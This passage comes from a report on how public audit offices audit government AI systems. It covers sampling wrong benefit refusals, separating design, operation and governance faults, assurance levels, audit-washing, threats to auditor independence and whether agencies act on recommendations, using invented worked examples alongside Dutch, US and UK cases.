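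The court also reports a successful trial of a chatbot that answers questions about its audit methods. Over the next few years it may develop agents that find and sort evidence in large collections of documents. It could also automate the extraction of data from invoices and contracts, so it may soon need checks like those in the contract example.

Under its *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), Austria's SAI, the Rechnungshof, gives priority to AI projects that take little effort and bring large benefits, and plans to apply the lessons to more complex ones later. People still make the fundamental decisions.

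### Does checking cancel the time saved?

If auditors have to read everything that the AI has read, it is hard to see what they gain from using it. In the other example in the FRC's guidance, a model summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, and the audit firm requires the auditor to read the minutes too. If reading a year's minutes takes four hours and reading the summary takes half an hour, the auditor spends four and a half hours instead of four.

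The summary might still improve the audit, because a tired reader could miss themes that run through several meetings, and the model looks for these. It might also help the auditor concentrate on the passages that matter. The FRC says a more complex system might let the firm in its example skip the full reading, but the firm isn't sure current models would be consistently good enough.

The case for lighter checks depends on how auditors would otherwise have done the work. The FRC argues that a firm may tolerate more faults in an AI tool's output if the whole procedure still reduces the risk of a wrong audit conclusion more than the alternatives would. In the contract example, auditors without the model might have read 60 random contracts and found about six with the clause. The model misses about a quarter of the clauses but finds about 368.

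The amount of checking needed depends on what the office wants to report. To state that at least 340 contracts contain the clause, it needs only the first sample, which took about three hours. An estimate of about 500, with a range of roughly 420 to 660, requires both samples and about 43 hours. If the agency needs a complete list to renegotiate every affected contract, neither sample is enough, and someone may have to read most of the contracts. The objection therefore applies to some uses, but not to a finding that needs only an estimate.

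Lighter checks also depend on reviewers noticing errors. An office can measure how often they do by planting mistakes in AI summaries during a training exercise, just as auditors can test officials who review a benefits system. If reviewers catch only half of the planted mistakes, a rule that someone must review every output gives much less protection than it appears to.

There is little measured evidence on whether AI saves auditors more time than they spend checking its output. The European Court of Auditors acknowledges that AI agents will need robust human oversight and that some efficiency gains may not come immediately. GAO still has to develop processes for tracking the costs and benefits of its AI uses.

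Large private firms have used automated tools for years, but the FRC found that none of the six largest in Britain formally monitored how these tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used a tool, often for licensing. The firms supplied this information in 2024, when they used generative AI for assistants such as chatbots but not yet for the audit tools under review. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that Deloitte was using AI to review board minutes and complex contracts, so at least one firm was already using it for the kind of work in the FRC's examples.

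The FRC published its newer guidance on 30 March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. The guidance describes monitoring a tool's performance and its effect on audit quality as potentially valuable but does not require it.

An SAI could measure the effect itself. The invented audit office might take 40 similar document reviews, choose 20 at random for the AI tool and have the teams record all their hours, including the time spent writing instructions and checking answers. Other auditors, who don't know which teams used the tool, would then check a sample from each group for errors. If the reviews took an average of 100 hours without the tool and 105 hours with it, including 35 hours of checking, the tool would have added five hours per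 review. It could still be worth using if those reviews contained fewer errors.

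## Reaching and reporting a conclusion

After testing, the auditor must decide how serious the errors are. For the invented agency's heating allowance, reviewers found 64 wrong refusals in a random sample of 400, or 16%. Parliament will also want to know how much harm the refusals did, what caused them and whether the system is still making them.

### Weighing the errors

The auditor can sort the 64 cases by what happened to each household. Suppose 13 won an appeal after about two months, 47 never got the money, and four never got it and also had their heating cut off. Each case in the sample stands for 25 of the year's 10,000 refusals, so about 100 households lost their heating. Because this estimate rests on only four cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 250, but even 30 would belong in the report's summary.

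A single score could combine these cases, for example by counting a household without heating as ten lost payments. That may be enough to choose which system to audit, but in a conclusion it would hide a judgement that readers may not share. It seems better to report the number of cases for each kind of harm separately.

A low rate can also hide serious harm. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the Algemene Rekenkamer's May 2026 report on the Dutch justice ministry, gives an example from criminal records rather than AI. Officials knew of 867 cases recorded under the wrong name. Nineteen involved very serious crimes, such as murder or terrorism, and in three of those 19 the offender had not served the sentence. Those three are about 0.3% of the 867 cases, but few readers would call that acceptable.

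The direction of an error also matters. Judges use the Dutch probation service's reports when deciding on sentences and early release (DutchNews.nl, 2026), so a risk category that is too high could lead them to keep someone in prison, and one that is too low could lead them to release someone who reoffends. The inspectorate's simulation found errors in both directions, but OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions only underestimated risks.

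### Separating the causes

Suppose the auditor traces the 64 wrong refusals and finds three groups:

- In 22 cases, the model counted a lodger's income as part of the household's. This is a fault of **design**, because the developers built the model that way.
- In 30 cases, the model applied the income limit that parliament had raised in July. This is a fault of **operation**, because the model had worked under the old limit and nobody updated it.
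- In 12 cases, the auditor could not find the cause.

The 30 cases also point to a **governance** fault. Nobody at the agency was responsible for telling the model's developers when the law changed. If the auditor recommended only that the agency retrain the model, the same problem could recur after the next change in the law.

### Stating what the finding covers

A finding about an AI system needs to state the version, the period and the population of decisions it covers. For example, "In 2025, an estimated 16% of the heating-allowance refusals that version 3 issued were wrong" is harder to dispute than "The heating-allowance system makes wrong refusals", because the agency can't answer it by pointing to a newer version or a different benefit.

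The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) limited the scope of its audit of iTrechter, an algorithm that searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for suspicious patterns. Several police teams use iTrechter, but the court examined only how one team uses it on main transport routes such as motorways. Members of parliament later asked whether the court had checked the cameras against privacy law. The court replied in *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026) that it had examined only how the police managed the risks of iTrechter itself.

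An audit finding applies to the version of the system that was audited, which the agency may since have updated. Suppose the invented agency installs version 4 in February 2026, two months before the auditor's report comes out. The finding still holds for the households that version 3 refused, and the agency still owes them money, but the finding no longer describes the system in use.

The auditor can run the old sample through version 4. Suppose it approves 50 of the 64 households that version 3 wrongly refused. The agency might announce that it has fixed almost 80% of the errors. But the auditor also runs the 400 sampled approvals, and version 4 refuses four households that version 3 had correctly approved. Each of those stands for 225 households:

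wrong refusals by version 4 = 14 × 25 + 4 × 225 = 350 + 900 = 1,250

That is only 22% fewer than the 1,600 under version 3. The estimate is rough because the 900 is based on four cases and could be anywhere from about 250 to 2,300. The auditor could report that version 4 corrects most of the known errors but may have introduced new ones, and that the agency needs a larger test.

### Four conclusions for the invented agency

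| Sample conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| In 2025, the tests found refusals of the heating allowance by version 3 wrong above the tolerable rate of 5%. | A random sample of the year's refusals, an independent decision on each, logs that confirm the version, and a limit set before the tests |
| From March to August 2025, no more than 5% of the chatbot's answers were wrong or incomplete. | A random sample of real answers, written scoring rules, and a range that lies wholly below 5% |
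| In 2025, officials' review of recommended refusals of the childcare supplement did not reliably catch errors. | A test with planted errors, a comparison group that saw no recommendations, and logs of what officials opened |
| We could not obtain the evidence to conclude whether the letter summaries that officials used in 2025 were accurate. | Proof that neither the agency nor the supplier kept the summaries, and a record of the other methods the auditor tried |

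The auditor can draw the conclusion about the chatbot if raters fail eight of 400 answers (2%), because the true failure rate is then probably between 0.9% and 3.9%. If raters fail 14 (3.5%), the auditor can't draw it, because the range then extends to about 5.8%.

In the childcare supplement case, officials accepted 30 of the 50 planted errors. Auditors can therefore conclude that the officials' review is a weak safeguard, even if the system rarely makes mistakes.

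An agency might present the last conclusion as a clean result, or a newspaper might call it a scandal. The auditor can make both misreadings harder by adding what the evidence does support. For example, the auditor could report that officials relied on summaries of 600,000 letters and that the agency can't show those summaries were accurate.

In its iTrechter audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer found two gaps in the evidence. The police team did not record what the algorithm's alerts led to, so the auditors could not establish how many alerts officers followed up or how many of those produced a result. The police also could not show that all the underlying IT was secure, because some of the software was too old for them to demonstrate that it followed normal security principles. The auditors did not report that the system was useless or that anyone had broken into it.

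In its financial audits, the Dutch court calls an amount that is wrong an "error", and an amount that the minister can't show to be right an "uncertainty". It adds the two together and gives a negative opinion if the total exceeds a set limit. An auditor of AI could use the same distinction. Suppose reviewers had found six wrong approvals in 400 and another ten with missing files. The auditor could report that 1.5% were wrong and that nobody could verify a further 2.5%. Reporting that 4% were wrong would be inaccurate, but the agency has not shown that it meets its 2% limit.

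### How much assurance an AI audit can give

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) recommend that an audit report state whether the system met each criterion, what the overall result was, whether the assurance is limited or reasonable, and what the audit left out. They borrow this approach from financial auditing, which has four types of opinion, including the disclaimer, in which the auditor expresses no opinion and explains why.

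AI auditing has no equivalent set of outcomes that most auditors accept. Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, end in "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". These labels grade the company's compliance but don't show how strong the evidence was. An auditor can have strong evidence that a system is mediocre, or only weak evidence that it is good.

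*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading the evidence. It sets out four assurance levels for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Few audits of a benefits system would need the top level, but an SAI could state an assurance level for each conclusion.

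An SAI can probably give reasonable assurance about a narrow, checkable claim about past decisions, such as the claim about refusals. Besides a 95% confidence range, which allows only for chance in drawing the sample, the auditor needs evidence that the file of refusals was complete and that the reviewers were right. Reasonable assurance seems out of reach for the claim "the system is fair", because that claim covers every group, several conflicting measures and future decisions.

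The level also depends on who did the testing. Lam and colleagues prefer that the audited organisation run its own tests and the auditor verify them. This takes less of the auditor's time, and they argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be too involved to judge them critically. They acknowledge that testing by the auditor protects better against rubber-stamping. They disclose that they all work for a company that sells AI audits.

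Their approach suits an agency with a competent testing team. Auditors would have had little to verify at Australia's tax office, which had set no performance benchmarks for the 14 models they examined. An agency that designs the tests also chooses what they measure. An SAI could rerun the agency's tests, add a small random sample of its own and have a colleague from outside the audit team review that sample.

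### Can an audit make a poor system look good?

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu argue that an inadequate audit can be worse than none because it lets an organisation claim credit without fixing anything, which they call "audit-washing". One of their examples is HireVue, which marketed its AI hiring product as having passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned how independent the auditors were and how much they had examined, and people had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the result.

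An SAI's independence removes some of the causes of overly favourable conclusions. A company can look for an auditor who is likely to pass it, which Lam and colleagues call opinion shopping. A ministry can't choose its SAI or withhold a fee, and SAIs usually publish their reports. An SAI's right to see documents also makes it harder for an agency to show only its best results.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that large audit firms, chains of subcontractors and tight deadlines could weaken audits of online platforms. An SAI can usually set its own timetable, but if it hires such a firm to test a model, it may face some of the same problems.

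Weak audit criteria remain weak even when the auditor is independent. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain AI hiring tools but doesn't require the tools to pass. An SAI that audited an agency against a similar rule could truthfully report that the agency fully complied, even if its tool was biased.

Reporting a conclusion doesn't make anyone act on it. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, published in 2020, that was harshly critical of the company. The company said it would not make every change the auditors called for. Rashad Robinson, a civil rights campaigner, called the audit a road map without a vehicle. Most SAIs can't compel anyone to act either, although a parliamentary committee can question a minister in public.

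An SAI's own wording can also falsely reassure readers. According to the chart heading in the iTrechter report, the police manage many of the risks well. This describes the results fairly, but someone who read only the heading would not learn that the police had never done the data protection assessment the law requires. An auditor could put the most serious failure in the heading, or at least next to it.

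### Threats to the auditor's independence

An SAI may have to **audit a system it has advised on**. Suppose the invented agency asks the audit office whether 0.70 is a sensible threshold for recommending that officials refuse the childcare supplement, and the office agrees that it is. If an audit two years later finds the threshold unsuitable, the office would have to criticise its own advice. New York's rules bar anyone who helped to develop a hiring tool from auditing it. An SAI often has no other body to hand the audit to, so it is safer to publish general criteria, as the Dutch court did, and leave particular settings to the agency. If the office has already given advice, it can disclose this in the report, assign different staff to the audit and ask another country's SAI to review the work.

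Auditors may also **depend on the agency's data scientists**, who can give them misleading data without intending to. Suppose one of these scientists extracts the year's heating-allowance refusals for the auditor. The database changes a decision to "approved" when a claimant wins an appeal, so the extract omits 320 wrong refusals that the agency overturned. The remaining 9,680 refusals include 1,280 wrong ones, so the measured error rate is 13.2% instead of 16%. The auditor could catch this by comparing the 9,680 with the number of refusal letters the agency sent. Someone on the audit team also needs to be able to read the query used to extract the data.

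A newer threat arises when the audit office and the agency use the same supplier's model. Suppose the agency's tool omits an important fact from 40 of 1,000 letter summaries. The audit office's tool runs on the same model, so it overlooks many of the same facts and finds only 12 omissions (1.2%). If people then read 200 of the summaries and find eight omissions (4%), the likely range for the true rate is about 1.7% to 7.7%. The tool's figure is below that range, so it must be missing some omissions. A different supplier's model might catch more, but it could share some of the weaknesses. An office that relies on one supplier for its daily work may also hesitate to criticise that supplier, and should disclose the connection.

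### Recommending a change

The Netherlands Court of Audit cautions that switching an algorithm off also carries risks, and that the government could not carry out its policies without algorithms. These risks matter when an auditor finds that 16% of a system's refusals are wrong and is considering whether to recommend switching it off. Automated rules calculate €15.8 billion in benefits a year for 5.7 million Dutch households, according to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Switching those rules off would probably leave many families waiting months for their money.

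For the heating allowance, the auditor can compare three options, using the earlier figures for officials working alone:

| Invented option | Wrong refusals a year | Wrong approvals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system as it is | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Return all decisions to officials | 1,000 | 5,800 |
| Keep automatic approvals and have officials review every refusal | 960 | 1,400 or more |

The last row assumes that officials would catch 40% of the wrong refusals, the same share as the planted errors they caught in the childcare test. They might also overturn some correct refusals, which would add wrong approvals. On these figures, reviewing the refusals looks better than switching the system off, but it requires enough staff for 10,000 reviews a year. The agency could try the reviews for three months, and the auditor could then check a new sample.

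### Whether anyone acts on the recommendations

GAO publishes the status of each recommendation it makes. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations about AI to 19 agencies. GAO reported that by July 2025, three agencies had carried out a total of four. The 15 recommendations that asked agencies to correct their lists of AI uses were all still open.

The count understates what agencies did. The White House budget office had issued most of the guidance that GAO asked for, but GAO kept its recommendation open because a template was missing. Most of the status notes on GAO's tracking page also date from 2024, so they may not show later progress. But GAO doesn't rely on an agency's word. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its list but didn't supply it, so GAO left the recommendation open.

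The status of a closed recommendation can also go out of date. GAO had asked the budget office to publish a plan for its AI guidance, and closed the recommendation in July 2024 because an executive order of October 2023 contained such a plan, with deadlines. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the tracking page still lists the recommendation as implemented.

Agencies often agree to recommendations long before they act on them. The US tax agency accepted all eight AI recommendations GAO made in March 2026, and GAO expected the first update in the autumn. Most of the 35 earlier recommendations concern lists, plans and guidance, so even implementing them all would not show that any AI system had become more accurate.

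In the Netherlands, the state secretary for digitalisation responded quickly to the 2022 audit of nine algorithms, promising to follow up risk assessments and bias checks with each organisation (Van Huffelen, 2022). The Netherlands Court of Audit found the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because it seemed at odds with the state secretary's intentions.

After the court criticised the lack of bias checks on the police's crime forecasts, a minister asked the police to tighten how they recorded such checks. The minister also told the Tweede Kamer that a police working group was following up the court's recommendations.

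Two years after the audit, the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* still listed the forecasting system as in use. The police phased it out from December 2025. The register's current entry attributes this to one of the police's own regular evaluations and doesn't mention the audit. The audit may have influenced that evaluation, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

An SAI has to test again to find out whether a recommendation has worked. The Algemene Rekenkamer plans to assess in its next annual audit whether the minister's measures on two IT problems at the justice ministry were effective. Its audit of iTrechter covers a different algorithm but gives some idea of how the police have changed since 2022. They now justify the characteristics in each profile with objective information, and a public prosecutor has to approve a profile before use, which reduces the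 risk of direct discrimination. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination.
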